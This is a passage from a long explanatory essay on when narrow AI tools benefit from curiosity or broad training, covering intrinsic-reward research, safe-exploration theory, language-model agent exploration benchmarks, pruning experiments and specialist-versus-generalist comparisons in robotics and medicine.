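A check can become less valuable as a fault becomes more likely. With these costs, a perfect check is worth most, $6.72, when the probability of a fault is 0.16, because ignoring the reading and taking the precaution then cost the same on average. At a probability of 0.9, the check is worth only $0.80, since the controller would take the precaution anyway.

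Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a vibration test detects 80% of failing bearings but also raises an alarm for 10% of sound ones. At a fault probability of 0.1, the test lowers the average cost from $5 to 0.17 × 8 + 0.02 × 50 = $2.36, so it is worth $2.64. At 0.01, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to only 0.075. Ignoring the alarm still costs less on average than the precaution, so the test is worth nothing because the controller would do the same thing whatever the result.

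### Rewards for surprise

These calculations need probabilities and costs, which a system cannot estimate at the start of its training. Reinforcement learning researchers often give such a system an intrinsic reward, a training signal for novelty or surprise that is added to the task reward. This is most useful when task rewards are sparse, so that an agent receives none until it has completed a long sequence of correct actions. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the first reward and so have nothing to learn from.

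Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for being wrong about the results of its own actions. Its intrinsic reward at time *t* is

*r*ₜ = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

where *s*ₜ₊₁ is the image the agent sees after acting, φ converts the image into a list of numbers called features, φ̂ is the agent's prediction of those numbers, and η sets the size of the reward. The prediction improves as the agent gets to know a place, so the reward there shrinks and the agent does better to go elsewhere.

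Features are necessary because an agent that had to predict every pixel could keep watching leaves move in the wind forever. The researchers trained φ on a separate task, working out the agent's action from the images before and after it. The leaves don't help with that task, so φ isn't trained to represent them.

The method was tested in a 3D maze with nine rooms, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When the vest was at least 270 steps away, a standard agent never learned to reach it, while the curious agent learned to in every run. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of training runs and the standard agent in none. Each method had only three runs, so the 66% is rough, but the contrast with the standard agent's failure is clear.

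Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the task reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. With features like those Pathak and colleagues used, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games, although the score played no part in its training. It did worse than the random agent in some games. The researchers suggest that game designers lay out their games so that looking for novelty leads to progress. A village water system isn't designed that way, so these scores may exaggerate what curiosity would achieve in other settings.

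### The noisy television

A reward for surprise can keep an agent stuck watching anything unpredictable. Suppose η is 2, so the reward equals the squared error, and a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.25 each time. If a new room gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and the agent's error halves with each visit, the reward falls to 0.25 on the second visit and about 0.06 on the third, so from then on the screen gives the larger reward. But the next digit has no value as information, because it doesn't help the agent decide anything.

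Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Pathak and colleagues tested a version of it by filling 40% of the agent's view with white noise that the agent couldn't affect, and it still found the vest. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, even with features like those that had filtered out the white noise, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

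The problem also arose in an ordinary game. In a second paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The test version sometimes repeated an agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step at the boundary would take it across.

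The researchers' alternative used two neural networks. The first, whose random weights never changed, converted each image into a list of numbers. The second learned to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent had seen. The agent's intrinsic reward was the second network's error, which was high for unfamiliar images. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same image, chance events no longer make the correct answer unpredictable.

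This agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human, 2,497 for an agent with no intrinsic reward and 400 for the one that was caught between rooms. On another game, Pitfall!, it scored no better than an agent without the bonus. Once it had collected all the points it reliably could, it often kept putting itself in danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, a habit that would be a serious fault in a warehouse robot. The researchers suggest that the agent may do this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in its experience.

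No single intrinsic reward works best in every environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) compared six of them in simulated networks of rooms and corridors. Agents that sought surprise spent much of their time in a room where actions had random results, even after they had learned all they could about it. Agents that sought information gain earned a reward only when an observation changed their estimates, so the random room eventually stopped rewarding them. Novelty-seeking agents kept returning to rarely visited places and were the best at finding a reward that appeared late and without warning, which is the situation closest to an unannounced change in a tool's surroundings. An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result in every class of environment.

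A pump's designers can get much of the benefit of that persistence by scheduling regular tests. If the controller repeats its noon test every week, it will detect wear that began after the first test, even if it isn't designed to seek novelty.

### When curiosity pays

According to the gwern.net essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, training or evolution produces curiosity only when it helps to earn reward. For curiosity to help, the surroundings must be new enough that the agent can't rely on what it already has, but not so unpredictable that exploring teaches it nothing useful. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefit to make up for the effort of learning it. The essay points out that plants are never curious and that the young are much more curious than the old.

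The bearing calculation fits these conditions. A check that costs $1 isn't worthwhile if it is worth $0.42 for a single decision, but if the answer holds for three such decisions, the check is worth up to $1.26. If the answer is erased from the controller overnight, or an engineer replaces the bearing the next morning, the check isn't worth its cost. Curiosity is even less useful in software that reads one scan at a time and can't request another, because nothing the software does affects its next input.

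Sharing experience among copies can also reduce each copy's need for curiosity. According to the essay, recorded data may already contain what the copies need to learn, including data from humans who made the mistakes themselves. Simulation may supply it, or a large fleet may come across enough cases in its ordinary work. Some randomness in the agents' actions may also be enough. If all these fail, each copy could commit to one hypothesis about the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and every copy would learn from the result. Individual copies would then look fanatical rather than curious.

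That last method might suit simulated agents or very cheap robots, but a taxi company can't let a car test a hypothesis until it is destroyed with a passenger inside. Sharing also helps only with facts that the copies have in common. If a new dairy opens in one village, learning about it doesn't help the other villages' controllers predict their own demand. And if 4,000 taxis run the same policy and all avoid the same street, the fleet collects no data about that street, however many hours it drives. Someone still has to seek out that information, but an engineer at headquarters can do so by sending a car there.

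### Information nobody knows to look for

The calculation for the bearing began with a known fault, a probability and a list of costs, but there are no such numbers for a condition that nobody has imagined. In an example from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a curious person digs in an odd-looking patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. A system that investigates only when it can calculate a benefit would miss it. This is a serious objection for narrow tools, because they most need to adapt to the conditions their designers failed to list.

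If Anyone Builds It replies that evolution shaped people's sense of which oddities deserve attention, because investigating certain kinds of things tended to be useful. A system could study past cases in which information turned out to be useful for unexpected reasons, and form a policy from them. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but dig up discoloured earth only when digging takes little effort.

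Such a policy can be simple. Suppose engineers have looked into 1,000 unexplained pump readings, and 20 of them led to discoveries that saved an average of $200 each. Looking into the next reading is worth about $4, even though nobody can say what it might reveal.

This reply is good but incomplete. The supplement is about superintelligence, which could work out such policies for itself, whereas a pump controller would depend on its makers to do so. A history of 1,000 readings may also contain no example of the rare disaster that matters most. The makers can set aside a fixed budget for checks with no obvious purpose, but they would be guessing at its size. Designers of a built-in drive must also guess how strong to make it and what should trigger it. The reward for unfamiliar images greatly raised the agent's score on Montezuma's Revenge, but it may also have kept the agent jumping over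 a skull once it could no longer reliably collect more points.

### Drives as a way to train

A better argument for drives is that they help developers train a capable system. A system can't estimate the value of information until it has some model of the world, and at the start of training it has none. A reward for novelty leads it to explore anyway. In the maze with the distant vest, the system learned the task with the bonus but never once completed it without. So a drive may be the most practical way to build a tool, even if the finished tool could work without it.

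Developers don't have to leave the curiosity bonus in place, since a finished system can work without rewards, as Drexler pointed out. They can withdraw the bonus towards the end of training, continue with the task reward alone, and then freeze the weights. This may not remove every habit the bonus produced. According to the supplement, language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Developers should therefore test whether a tool trained this way still explores when exploring can't help.

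Even in training, narrow tools often don't need the bonus, because designers who know what the job is can give frequent feedback, start some practice runs close to the goal, or supply demonstrations. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning works well when rewards are frequent, and that intrinsic rewards generally shouldn't help then. Other researchers had already trained agents on expert demonstrations to match or beat human experts at Montezuma's Revenge, though in a version of the game without the random repeats.

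The case for a curiosity drive is therefore strongest when a job has a distant goal and nobody can show the system how to reach it. Some research problems fit that description better than pumping water or reading scans does.

### The danger of trying everything

Exploration can also cause permanent damage, as when a taxi drives into deep water, and the game experiments don't capture this risk. In their study of curiosity without task rewards, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying only returned the agent to the start. The agent learned to avoid dying mainly because the start was familiar and therefore gave it little curiosity reward.

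*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result about this danger for asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This standard is weaker than it may seem, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

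The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost the maximum possible reward from then on. Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its normal ability to act.

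The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only 50 times. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but grants maximum reward for ever after the 51st try. An agent that never makes the 51st try would fall short of the best possible in that environment, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must try everything infinitely often.
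2. If one of those courses of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. With ε at 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have badly misled researchers who want to make exploration safe.

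The result concerns unlimited time and a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so it doesn't imply that a tool which explores a little will destroy itself. No bounded job requires such a guarantee. The pump's makers can rule out a world in which running the pump dry for the 51st time brings endless reward, and then the controller never has to test that possibility. The theorem does count against the idea that leaving fewer possibilities untested always makes a tool better.

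An agent that weighs the value of information can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts earning 1. Future rewards count for 10% less with each step. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn 1 falls to 1 in 103. One more try would then lower the expected score to 0.455 at best, so the agent should give up on it. The agent may miss large rewards as a result, which the paper describes as reasonable.

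An agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. Exploration is still dangerous when the mentor does it, so the mentor has to be one that won't do anything disastrous.

### How well language-model agents explore

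For an agent that runs on a language model, the practical question is whether it explores when a task requires it. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in three text-based simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents could take up to 100 actions and had no task except to explore. The researchers listed beforehand the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover, then measured the share each agent found.

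They then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared its success at tasks with and without the notes. The table shows averages over the three simulations.

| Explorer | Share of listed items found | Effect of its notes on task success, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
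| Qwen3-4B after task-only training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Poor exploration was worse than none, because incomplete or repetitive notes distracted the model that used them. Claude Opus 4.5 explored well without special training for these simulations.

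The researchers then trained the small models on five task attempts for every exploration attempt, and rewarded exploration by the share of listed items found. Qwen3-4B's average task success was 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task-only training, and it rose to 79.5% when the agent explored before starting. Agents with the mixed training also coped better when the researchers moved objects or changed the household's rules. When task-only agents failed, they often repeated the same invalid action. They never recovered from an error, while agents with the mixed training recovered from 20.1% of theirs.

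This is some of the best evidence that narrow training can fail to teach the information-seeking a job needs. It also partly supports rewarding exploration during training, but the reward here came from a list of facts worth finding, so watching a noisy television would have brought no reward. The makers of a narrow tool are well placed to write such a list, at least for the changes they can foresee.

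*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly found that agents' understanding of their surroundings suffered more from too little exploration than from trouble retrieving what they had stored in memory. It attributes this to training that rewards finishing a task in as few steps as possible.

The strongest general models have improved very quickly. In March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of original games with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players have to discover what counts as winning. Humans scored 100% and the best AI systems 0.26%. Later that year, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing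 far more exploratory actions than people.

Astra's result shows that a model can explore efficiently, but it can't show whether anything like a drive caused this. A company with a narrow tool may also prefer a small, cheap model, and the small models Ye and colleagues tested explored badly until they were trained to explore.

In both sets of tests, an agent learns by acting on a simulated world. The router assistant learns mostly by asking customers questions, which is a different skill, and good scores in a game don't show that an agent has it. The value of information can still be used to decide which questions are worth asking. If a blinking amber light means a loose cable and a steady one means an outage, the assistant should ask which the customer sees. If the advice is to restart the router either way, the question only wastes the customer's time.

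## Does a strong narrow tool have to be trained broadly?

Ye and colleagues trained small language models and found that they did their tasks better when the training also included exploration. A tool for one job may therefore need training on more than that job.

Breadth in training is the range of data and tasks a system learns from, and breadth in use is the range of tasks people give it. The two can differ greatly, as they do for the walking robot and the router assistant.

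The kind of extra training also matters. A forecaster for the village pump could learn from the water demand of a thousand other villages, which adds variety within its own job. It could also learn to forecast electricity use, which is a related job, or train on the text of the whole internet. Evidence that one of these helps is not evidence that the others do.

### A skill that networks learned only with its parts

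In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for a task that neural networks can't in practice learn from examples of that task alone. They hope strong narrow systems are possible, because such systems could be smaller, easier to verify and less likely to have dangerous abilities. But they observe that the most competent systems in any field today are general, and they wanted to know why.

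One invented task is based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. In a small version, each input has three control bits and nine task bits, and each control bit governs three of the task bits. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its three task bits. If several are on, the answer is the parity of all the task bits they govern.

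Suppose the task bits are 100 110 011 and each control bit governs one group, in order. The answer is odd when only the first control bit is on, because 100 contains one 1. It is even when only the second is on, because 110 contains two. When both are on, the six bits contain three 1s, so the answer is odd. A network that can already compute the two parities only has to combine them, since odd plus even is odd. The network has to learn from examples which task bits each control bit governs.

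The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit governed four of the task bits. The composite task, with all four control bits on, was to find the parity of 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the composite task and its four simple parts, and 27 of them learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

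Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge of it doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has identified 15 of the 16 relevant bits is still right only half the time, since the last bit can reverse the answer, so training has no small improvements to build on. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple tasks let the network first solve four smaller problems, each of which involves finding only four bits.

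Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer computes the four small parities and its second layer combines them. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. That was still better than training on the composite task alone, so this division of work between layers can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear how closely real tasks resemble it. They also point out that developers often train good specialised models on data from one field, and that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

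The training was broad only in that it included four other tasks, all parts of the job. Unrelated material, such as poems and recipes, would presumably not have helped. A designer who knows the parts of a job can supply examples of each and still train a narrow system. But nobody has a complete list of the parts of reading a scan or writing a program, and a large, varied dataset probably contains examples of many of them. This seems to be the experiment's strongest support for training broadly, and it weakens as designers learn more about the job.

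### Cutting a narrow network out of a broad one

Even if a network has to learn broadly, its makers could try to extract the part that does one job. They could use pruning, which deletes some of the network's neurons or other components, or distillation, which trains a smaller network to reproduce its output probabilities.

Networks don't necessarily devote each neuron to a single skill, which makes pruning harder. Suppose a network uses signal A for one skill and signal B for another, and one neuron carries A + B while a second carries A − B. The network can recover A by adding the two neurons' outputs and halving the result. Deleting the second neuron to get rid of B leaves the first still carrying both signals mixed together, so the deletion damages the wanted skill without removing the unwanted one.

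Michaud and colleagues found this kind of entanglement in networks that had learned two families of parity tasks. They wanted to keep one family's composite task and remove the other's. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the error on the wanted task, then pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy on the wanted task soon fell, but a little more training restored it. Even after they had pruned as many neurons as they could while preserving the wanted task, retraining could often restore some skill at the unwanted one. Entanglement varied with the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the unwanted task.

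Adding a penalty during training separated the wanted task from the unwanted one more cleanly. Each neuron adds the square root of the sum of its squared weights to the penalty, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5. The penalty pulls just as hard on a neuron with small weights as on one with large weights, so a neuron that contributes little shrinks to zero. After the researchers trained a parity network on the wanted task with this penalty, they could delete more of the network, and they couldn't restore the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

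They then compared ways of making a narrow network for handwritten digits. The general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the narrow task was to recognise only the even ones with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning the general network required fewer neurons and fewer training examples than distilling it or training from scratch. The other two methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but heavy pruning could. Pruning quickly, letting the accuracy collapse, and then retraining often worked best.

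The last comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and the task was to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. For a given final size and amount of training data, pruning followed by retraining again did much better than distillation or training from scratch. The comparison doesn't count the training of the general model itself, so it is relevant to a company that can download one, as most can, but it doesn't show that the broad route takes less training overall.

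After a moderate amount of retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, random deletion should have destroyed many of them and targeted deletion should have spared them. Either no such set exists or the measure of importance failed to identify it.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a more sophisticated one might preserve and remove skills more selectively. They didn't tune the settings of the language-model experiments for each model size. They also didn't test the digit and Python models on anything outside their narrow tasks, so it is unknown whether the pruned Llama could still do something unrelated, such as write a recipe. A company that hoped to limit a tool by pruning it would need to know this.

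### Training in generated worlds

The parity experiments added four tasks to a fifth. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested far greater breadth by having a program generate the tasks. Their paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground in which each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players.

To make a world, the program arranges blocks of terrain and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. To make a game, it builds goals from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. A player earns a reward at every moment its goal is met.

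The agents trained on 700,000 games. Choosing tasks at random from a fixed set didn't work well, so the training process kept adjusting the selection to the agents' current abilities. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that weren't in its training. Earning some reward is a low standard, and the agent's general behaviour wasn't the best way to play any particular game.

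The most important result for narrow tools is that about 30 minutes of further training on a single new task greatly improved the agent's score, whereas an agent that began with random weights often failed completely. Because of its broad training, the agent needed much less training on the task itself to become a specialist.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended the idea in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, faced tasks whose rules could be hidden from it. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA could discover a hidden rule only by experimenting.

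The program combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to give a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from, so the training process favoured those with the most estimated room for improvement. AdA got one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world was reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use what it had found out.

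The researchers then froze AdA's weights and gave it 1,000 new tasks. On over 80% of them, its score rose with more attempts. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training. Thirteen attempts take less than nine minutes. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players. The humans scored lower, but they reported lag in the controls, so their scores may not be a fair measure of their ability.

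AdA's first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only for single attempts, so in this case the ability to adapt within an episode didn't reduce performance when it couldn't be used. Variety also helped. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those trained on 200 million, especially when their networks were large.

AdA's pool of 25 billion training tasks still had gaps. Humans could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. Gaps like this are a reason to choose training tasks with the AI's intended job in mind, as well as to generate many of them.

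### What later work has added

Others have since repeated the basic result in different settings. *Kinetix* (2024) trained an agent on random two-dimensional physics problems, and the agent could then solve some problems that people had designed. It also needed less experience to learn difficult problems than an agent trained from scratch. In Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent practised in city scenes that another AI model had generated, and also improved at most of its test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

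*Scaling to Adapt* (2026), the newest work, measures more precisely how much a frozen model gains from recent experience. It trained a model to predict what would happen next in grid worlds that each had one unusual mechanism, then tested it on worlds that combined two. The model's accuracy was 31.6% with no examples from the new world and 69.3% after it had seen the results of 256 actions there. But when the new rule was a gate that blocked sideways movement, accuracy rose overall and fell in the cases where the gate mattered. In those cases, the model often predicted that things would pass through the gate. An engineer who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the model had adapted to it.

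Gains for robots are smaller. *VLRLA* (2026) trained a robot-control model on records of other policies learning six tasks, to teach it to improve from its own attempts without changing its weights. Its success rate rose by 17.6 percentage points on those six tasks but by only 7.3 on six new ones. *Vintix II* (2026) tested one model on 46 new control tasks. Given expert demonstrations, the model reached 78% to 102% of the expert's score in four areas, including driving and the control of buildings. Without demonstrations, its results on a set of robot-arm tasks were only moderate.

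### Specialists and generalists in robotics

A company that needs a robot for one job can train a specialist for it or buy a generalist that does many jobs. Recent comparisons have found small differences between the two, some favoring the specialist and others the generalist.

In *Being-H0.5* (2026), the specialist performed best on real robots, but the generalist did nearly as well. In *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), however, a single model trained on several tasks and robots succeeded 91.67% of the time, compared with 86.67% for models tuned separately for each task. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), single-task experts did slightly better on average than policies trained on many tasks.

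The last of these also reports that one training run on 16 tasks needed 2.9 times fewer steps than 16 separate runs for a similar improvement. That helps a company that wants all 16 skills. But if the separate runs are equally long, the joint run takes as many steps as about 5.5 of them, so a company that wants only one skill would do better to train for that skill alone.

*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one general policy to control 12 different humanoid robots, and specialists to control one robot each. The general policy earned about 85% of a specialist's total reward. But with further training on a particular robot, it learned faster than a policy that started from scratch and ended about 10% ahead of the specialist. As in XLand, the best narrow system began with broad training, although here that meant training on different robots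 doing the same job.

### Specialists and generalists in medicine

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about tools that answer doctors' written questions. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best general model scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the two specialised products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

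In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 main questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on HealthBench questions, by a smaller margin.

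Each study has a weakness that favours its winner. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that reviewers of the first study thought the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training. A panel of AI models also graded the models' responses on those benchmarks. However, doctors graded a third test of 100 real questions, and the general models won that too. OpenEvidence accuses the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers say they made the required disclosures. In the second study, OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors. The main questions were also the kind it had tuned its product to answer.

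Neither result is strong evidence on whether a medical tool needs broad training. OpenEvidence is itself a large language model, and it differs from its rivals in many ways besides the breadth of its training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it notes that the models also differed in size, design and generation, so the result couldn't show that medical training was ineffective.

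Specialists have a clearer advantage in some image tasks. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an MRI scan and a PET scan of the same patient were properly lined up. The best general model was right 85.6% of the time. ResNet-18, a small image network trained on this task, matched or beat it except when the training set was as small as 21 patients. On a different pair of scan types, however, the network became less accurate as it was trained on more data from the first pair, which would matter to a hospital that changed its scanners.

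Specialised tools can appear far better than general models. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 54 classic vision tasks. In tracing blood vessels in the retina, a specialised network scored 97.5 out of 100 and the best general model scored 18.8. But the specialised network could read the image's pixels directly, while the general models had to look at the image and then write a program that drew the vessels without access to it. The specialised methods also did well mainly where their training matched the task. On several tasks with hidden structure, such as drawing a room's floor plan, borrowed specialised methods scored between 0.03 and 7.1.

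The general models ChatGPT and Claude outperformed specialised medical models at wound care in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), scoring 72.5% and 62.1% on wound images they had not seen before. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3, did no better than the original. The researchers attribute these results to the task, which requires judgement about treatment as well as recognition of what is in the picture.

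MedGemma did much better with CT scans, where it clearly outperformed the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash, but its general knowledge had declined (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* found only minor losses of general knowledge in earlier versions. It also calculated that the smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison, which might be reason enough for a hospital to choose it.

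*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) suggests that training a model broadly within its field may matter more than training it beyond that field. Its model, Neuro-VL, was trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from routine care, and outperformed leading general models and other specialised ones at locating, describing and diagnosing abnormalities. The researchers contrast it with models built for a single narrow task, because it learned many skills from varied examinations and doctors' reports.

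### Why chess and proteins are different

Some of the strongest narrow systems learned nothing outside their field. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and beat Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time. The strongest chess programs are still specialised.

They also lead in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Xinhua's Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team won several categories of the field's main international contest in November 2026. Its system, EnsembleFold, adds information about how related proteins evolved, runs several prediction programs, and picks the best of the structures they propose. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe another specialised model, ESMFold2, whose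 open atlas greatly increases the number of proteins with predicted structures.

General models are beginning to attempt this work. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, which is the step EnsembleFold relies on.

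Chess and protein folding are unusually well suited to narrow training because the input contains nearly everything that matters. A chess position alone determines the best move, and a protein's sequence, together with those of its relatives, largely determines its shape. By contrast, the best treatment for a wound may depend on whether the patient lives alone.

Good feedback is also plentiful. The rules of chess automatically determine the result of every game, and biologists have spent decades determining protein structures by experiment and publishing them. The rules of chess and the physics of proteins don't change either, so they still apply when a program encounters an unfamiliar position or protein.

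Self-play also supplies the easy cases that the parity networks needed. Early in training, a chess program plays a copy of itself that leaves pieces undefended, so it can learn to capture them before it learns anything subtle. The program needs broad training, but only within chess. Even broad training within a game may leave gaps, as KataGo's defeats at Go showed.

Checking whether two scans line up is more like chess than wound care in these respects. The answer is in the images, and a developer can make any number of misaligned pairs by shifting one of the scans. Driving has few of these advantages.

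### Separable skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what a general model's ability consists of. It may be a large collection of skills, each with its own machinery inside the network. In that case, engineers should in principle be able to transfer the machinery for one job into a small network without losing anything the job needs. Or the ability may come from what the paper calls "a single unified algorithm", which every task uses. A narrow system as strong as a general one could then be hard to build, because cutting the algorithm down would weaken it for every job.

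Skills can share neurons and still be separable, so the random pruning result doesn't establish that there is a single algorithm, even though it revealed no separate Python neurons. In the example with A + B and A − B, both neurons carry both signals, but simple arithmetic separates the signals perfectly. The parity networks were somewhat like this, because the penalty on neurons' weights removed one task and kept the other. AdA is better evidence for a shared algorithm. It seems to have learned a way of experimenting and refining that it could apply to thousands of tasks, and it is hard to see which part of that a designer could discard for a tool that needed to adapt to only one of them. However, AdA is very different from a language model, and nobody has tried to cut it down.

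If the model's skills are separable, the internet provider with the router assistant could remove its ability to write poetry and give tax advice, and get a small, cheap assistant that was just as good with routers. If they aren't, the smaller assistant might handle common questions perfectly but fail when a customer described a fault that wasn't in the manual. The Python experiment couldn't have detected this loss because it measured average performance on ordinary programs, and rare, difficult cases barely affect the average. A better test would compare the full and pruned models on unusual cases within the same job.

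## How do designers keep a capable system to its purpose, and what does it cost?

Pruning may one day turn a general model into one that can help only with routers. Until then, the internet provider can restrict a general model's knowledge, the requests it answers, the tools it can use, or where and when it runs.

Any of these restrictions can fail by letting through work outside the tool's scope or by blocking work inside it. The rates of both failures matter, because a tool that refuses every request never leaves its scope but also never does its job.

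### Removing knowledge

A developer can filter a subject out of the training data. In principle this is the strongest restriction, since no prompt can extract a fact that the weights don't contain. The model may still infer the fact from related ones, or use it if someone pastes it into the conversation.

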